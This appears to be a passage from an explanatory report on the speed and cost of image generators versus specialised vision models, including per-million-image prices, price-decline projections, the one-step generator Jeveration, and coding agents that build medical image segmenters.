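Depth Anything V2 was about 550 times as fast as Qwen-Edit-2511, which needs 40 seconds to process one frame. More processors would not make Qwen-Edit-2511 usable in a moving car. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,200 frames in 40 seconds, so 1,200 processors could process every frame, but each depth map would still arrive 40 seconds late. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 550 metres in that time.

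Depth Anything V2 is also too slow to process every frame. At 72 milliseconds per image, it would handle about 14 of the 30 frames each second. YOLO26, which needs at most 12 milliseconds on a much weaker chip, would easily process all 30.

The speed gap is much smaller for indirect requests, known as reasoning segmentation. SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL took 23 seconds per picture, about half as long as the image generator Flux.2-dev. SAM 3 alone takes about 30 milliseconds on a similar chip, so the language model accounts for nearly all of the delay. Users must therefore choose between slow systems like these two and faster but less accurate ones such as SAMTok.

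### What a million images cost

Google charges per picture for its image generators, at half price for batch jobs that can wait. The table shows what a million answers would cost at about one megapixel. The costs include the input photographs, which add about 1%, but not any text the model writes while reasoning. The input cost for Nano Banana 2 is based on the 1,120 tokens per photograph listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, and the same number is assumed for the Lite version. The prices predate Nano Banana 2.1.

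| Model | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | $135,000 | $68,000 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $68,000 | $34,000 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | $34,000 | $17,000 |

At the speeds Di and colleagues measured, Depth Anything V2 would process a million images in about 20 hours on one H800, while Qwen-Edit-2511 would need 11,000 hours, or 15 months. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the jobs would cost about $60 and $33,000. Even at $800 an hour, Depth Anything V2 would cost less than the cheapest Google option in the table.

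Video generators are far more expensive. Google charges $0.40 per second for Veo 3, so one eight-second video costs $3.20. The best-of-ten scores in the Veo 3 study require ten videos per photograph, which would cost $32 at this price.

Written answers are cheaper. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the lowest average error in ProbeGen's counting test, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. If each question used 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, a million questions would cost $3,300.

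For small jobs, the price per image matters less than the cost of building a specialised model. Let F be that building cost, including labels, and let g and s be the costs per image of the general and the specialised model. The specialised model becomes cheaper after

N = F / (g − s)

images. With F = $5,000, g = $0.067 and s close to zero, N is about 75,000 images, or 42 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. A museum with 2,000 paintings would pay about $135 for masks from Nano Banana 2, so it would have little reason to train a model if the masks were good enough.

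### Whether falling prices will close the gap

AI prices have fallen quickly, so a large cost gap today may not last. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on each of six language benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year between April 2023 and March 2025, depending on the benchmark and the score. The steepest falls came late in that period, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will continue.

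Prices have fallen more slowly by other measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but by a factor of only 3.23 on the harder AIME 2024. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Du tracks the prices of whole tiers of models, whereas Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance.

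The next table applies these rates to the 550-fold gap between Qwen-Edit-2511 and Depth Anything V2, assuming the specialised model gets no cheaper.

| Rate for language models | Years to close a 550-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 900 times cheaper each year | 0.9 |
| 24.5 times cheaper each year | 2.0 |
| 9 times cheaper each year | 2.9 |
| 3.23 times cheaper each year | 5.4 |
| Half the price every 1.10 years | 10 |
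| Half the price every 1.55 years | 14 |

That assumption favours the general model, because cheaper chips reduce the cost of both general and specialised models. Only improvements specific to generators, such as fewer generation steps or smaller networks, narrow the cost gap.

Google's image prices allow a rough check of whether the language-model rates also apply to images. The original Nano Banana costs $0.039 per picture and the newer Nano Banana 2 Lite costs $0.0336, a fall of only 14%, although the newer model may be better. The price fell faster between two models with similar performance. Nano Banana 2 costs half as much as Nano Banana Pro and scored within about two points of it on all six of ProbeGen's segmentation benchmarks. Google introduced the Pro model in late 2025 and made Nano Banana 2 generally available in May 2026. If the price halved every six months, it would fall fourfold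 each year and close a 550-fold gap in four to five years. This rate comes from a single pair of models, and list prices also reflect what a company chooses to charge.

Much of the fall in language-model prices came from smaller models reaching scores that once required large ones. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a much smaller model, scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Vision models may get cheaper in the same way, but developers who shrink a generator for one high-volume task may end up with something close to a specialised model.

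### Devices with fixed limits

A lower price doesn't help if the answer arrives too late. Nano Banana 2 Lite makes a picture in four seconds, according to Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026). A 30-frame-per-second camera records 120 frames in that time. Sending pictures to a data centre adds further delay. Running the model on the device avoids this delay but requires enough memory and power. In ProbeGen, Qwen-Edit-2511 used 62 gigabytes of memory, about 18 times as much as Depth Anything V2.

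*A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes small specialised models that check whether a laboratory robot's work surface is set up correctly. On a MacBook Pro without a graphics processor, the whole check took a median of 2.10 seconds. Preparing the image took 1.24 seconds, segmentation took 0.62 and classifying 14 cropped pictures took 0.19. Even an instant segmentation model would therefore have saved less than a third of the time.

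The same checker took longer in the cloud, at 3.2 seconds per picture on the server plus an estimated 1.1 seconds for the network and browser. The network and browser delay alone lasts 33 frames of video, which is too long for a moving car even if the model were instant. The robot can wait a few seconds, so a four-second generator might be fast enough for it. One evaluation run used 280 pictures, which would cost about $9.40 with Nano Banana 2 Lite, but nobody has tested the generator's accuracy on this job.

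### A generator that answers in 78 milliseconds

Image generators are slow mainly because they build a picture in many steps. In *Jeveration* (November 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues presented a model that generates a 512 × 512 picture in one step, which takes 78 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200. The model adds about a billion trained weights to Qwen3.5-4B, a multimodal language model whose own weights stay frozen.

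Jeveration represents a picture as 128 codes, each chosen from a table of 8,192, and a decoder turns the codes into pixels. The hard part is choosing all the codes at once. Suppose a picture had only two codes and a prompt fitted two pictures equally well, AA and BB. If the model chose each code independently, half of its pictures would be AB or BA, which mix parts of the two pictures.

Jeveration avoids this by drawing one random state ξ per picture and sharing it among all positions. For a prompt y and codes c₁, c₂, …, the probability of a picture is

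q(c | y) = E_ξ [ q₁(c₁ | y, ξ) · q₂(c₂ | y, ξ) · … ]

where E_ξ is the average over random states. In the example, some states would lead both positions to choose A and others would lead both to choose B.

The same weights also perform segmentation, depth estimation and surface normal estimation, taking about 78 milliseconds per answer. The results below are for NYUv2, with segmentation into 13 broad classes. Liu and colleagues trained Jeveration on this dataset, so these results do not show zero-shot transfer.

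| Model | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth error | Depth, δ1 | Surface normals, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeveration | 67.7 | 0.267 m | 0.898 | 24.2° |
| Same base, a separate model per task | 67.8 | 0.246 m | 0.915 | 21.2° |
| Same base, these three tasks only | 67.3 | 0.253 m | 0.912 | 23.0° |
| DeepLabV3+, an older specialised network | 53.5 | 0.393 m | – | 22.0° |

Adding image generation to the training left segmentation almost unchanged but made depth and surface normal estimates somewhat worse. Vision Banana, which did not train on NYUv2, had a depth accuracy (δ1) of 0.948 and a surface normal error of 17.8 degrees. The two evaluations may differ in detail, but Jeveration, though fast, is evidently not the most accurate model available.

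Jeveration also uses separate output heads for measurements, whereas Vision Banana draws them as pictures. The heads read 432 positions in the picture and return classes, distances or directions. In this respect, Jeveration is more like DINOv3 with several heads than an image generator. It shows that one set of weights can generate pictures and measure scenes quickly, but not that generating a picture is an efficient way to deliver measurements.

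### Coding agents that build segmenters

Cheaper generators reduce g, the general model's cost per image, and coding agents can reduce F, the cost of building a specialised model. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs with little human help.

*Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent received a short description of a task, labelled scans and an ordinary processor (CPU), but had no internet access. The 13 tasks included outlining heart chambers in ultrasound, narrowed arteries in X-rays and brain tumours in MRI. Eight tasks used datasets released after the agents' training data ended, so the agents could not have memorised them.

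The comparison was with nnU-Net, the standard framework for medical segmentation, which chooses its own settings for each dataset and trains a network on a graphics processor. The main score was the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted mask P with the true mask G:

Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Dice is higher than IoU unless the two masks match exactly or don't overlap at all. If each mask has 100 pixels and they share 80, Dice is 0.80 and IoU is 0.67.

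In one setting, the agents could use only classical methods, such as brightness thresholds, and had four hours. In the main setting, they had eight hours and could train neural networks from random weights. These are the mean Dice scores:

| Tasks | nnU-Net | Agents, classical methods, best | Agents, neural networks, median | Agents, neural networks, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 2D tasks | 0.605 | 0.494 | 0.574 | 0.602 |
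| Four 3D tasks | 0.779 | 0.685 | 0.637 | 0.664 |

On the 2D tasks, the agents' best programs from about three runs per task reached 99% of nnU-Net's score. A single run of one agent should be expected to score closer to the median, which is 95%. Matching nnU-Net also doesn't make a program ready for hospital use, since 24.0% of the agents' masks and 25.8% of nnU-Net's on these tasks had a Dice below 0.5. One of the agents' three wins was at finding narrowed arteries in the CARDIAG dataset, where their score of 0.152 and nnU-Net's 0.090 are both too low to be useful.

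The agents did worse on 3D scans, probably because of their limited computing power. Training nnU-Net for these tasks took a median of 27 hours on a GPU, while the agents had eight hours on a CPU. The classical programs beat the neural networks on these scans.

The median build with neural networks took 5.8 hours. Using Claude as the language model cost about $2.70 per session, excluding the labels, which someone with medical knowledge still has to provide. With F at $2.70, the formula above gives a break-even point of 40 images at Nano Banana 2's standard price. If the user must first pay $5,000 for labels, the break-even point goes back up to about 75,000 images.

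The agents did not need existing segmentation models. Letting Claude Opus 5.5 use and fine-tune MedSAM and MedSAM2, two networks pretrained to segment medical images, raised Dice by only 0.005 on six 2D tasks. But Cao and colleagues note that in earlier work, autonomous agents mostly trailed human experts on ReX-MLE, a 2025 benchmark based on medical imaging competitions.

### Why the agents could not judge their own masks

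Each finished program is narrowly specialised and gives the same answer every time it processes the same scan. Cao and colleagues then had the agents review their programs' masks on new scans without seeing the correct answers. An agent saw the mask's outline drawn over the scan and could revise the mask up to five times.

This raised mean Dice by 0.027, improving 1,985 of 12,336 masks and making 984 worse. The agents were good at noticing large areas that the program had wrongly included, but made almost no progress after the first revision.

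The agents were poor at judging whether a revision had helped. They changed 2,107 cases and rated the new version higher in 91% of them, but the true Dice rose in only 50%. In one example, an agent raised its rating from 45 to 65 out of 100 while Dice fell from 0.85 to 0.46. Across different scans, the ratings tracked true Dice somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.47. An agent could often tell a hard scan from an easy one, but it had much more trouble choosing between two outlines on the same scan.

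As with Veo 3's masks, judging an outline probably takes much the same knowledge as drawing it. An agent that mistakes a shadow in an ultrasound picture for part of the heart wall will accept an outline that includes the shadow.

The researchers also had agents train a separate network to estimate Dice without the correct mask. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 with true Dice across all masks, but only 0.25 among revisions of the same case. The agents had trained it partly on artificially damaged masks, and it learned to recognise that damage better than the small errors their programs made. In the median run, the network's estimates closed none of the gap between unaided review and review with true scores.

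To find out how much a reliable score would help, Cao and colleagues told the agents the true Dice after each revision. They did this for 14 program–task pairs, with 20 scans each:

| Condition | Mean Dice | Share of failed masks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.659 | – |
| Review by eye | 0.689 | 30% |
| Review with true Dice | 0.790 | 85% |
| nnU-Net | 0.765 | – |

Knowing the score helped the agents mainly by leading them to draw better masks. Of the 0.101 gain over review by eye, 0.089 came from better masks and 0.012 from choosing among them. Requiring more revisions without showing scores had almost no effect. In a test on four tasks, rounds two to five added 0.004 without scores and 0.119 with them.

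The 0.790 score is an upper limit, like the best-of-ten scores for Veo 3, because calculating true Dice requires the correct mask, which someone who needs a segmenter does not have. Cao and colleagues conclude that progress now depends on estimating a mask's quality without the correct one for comparison.

### Large models as teachers for small ones

A small model can also learn from a large one, either by training on data the large model has labelled or by imitating its outputs, which is called distillation. The user then needs the slow model only during training and runs the fast one afterwards. For example, the small tracker from *Point Prompting* was almost as accurate as the video generator that labelled its training videos. Meta's smaller DINOv3 networks learned from the large one, and AI checkers helped label SAM 3's training data.

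Another case is Jeveration, whose training pictures include some made by the larger generator Qwen-Image. Its one-step version learned from a slower version that fills in a picture's codes over several rounds. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions, the slower version scored only 0.32 when Liu and colleagues limited it to one step. The one-step version scored 0.74.

Using a generator to label a training set can cost less than running it on every picture. At Google's batch price, Nano Banana 2 could produce masks for 10,000 manga pages for about $340, and a publisher could train a small model on them. But Nano Banana 2 scored only 55.4 gIoU on manga, so many of the masks would be wrong, and the small model might learn the errors. People would have to check at least some of the masks.

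Coding agents can't yet take over that checking. Of the masks that changed in quality when agents reviewed them unaided, about a third got worse, so retraining on all of them would add new errors along with the corrections. Cao and colleagues suggest a cycle in which corrected masks are used to train the next program and a small set of human-labelled scans is held back to test each version.
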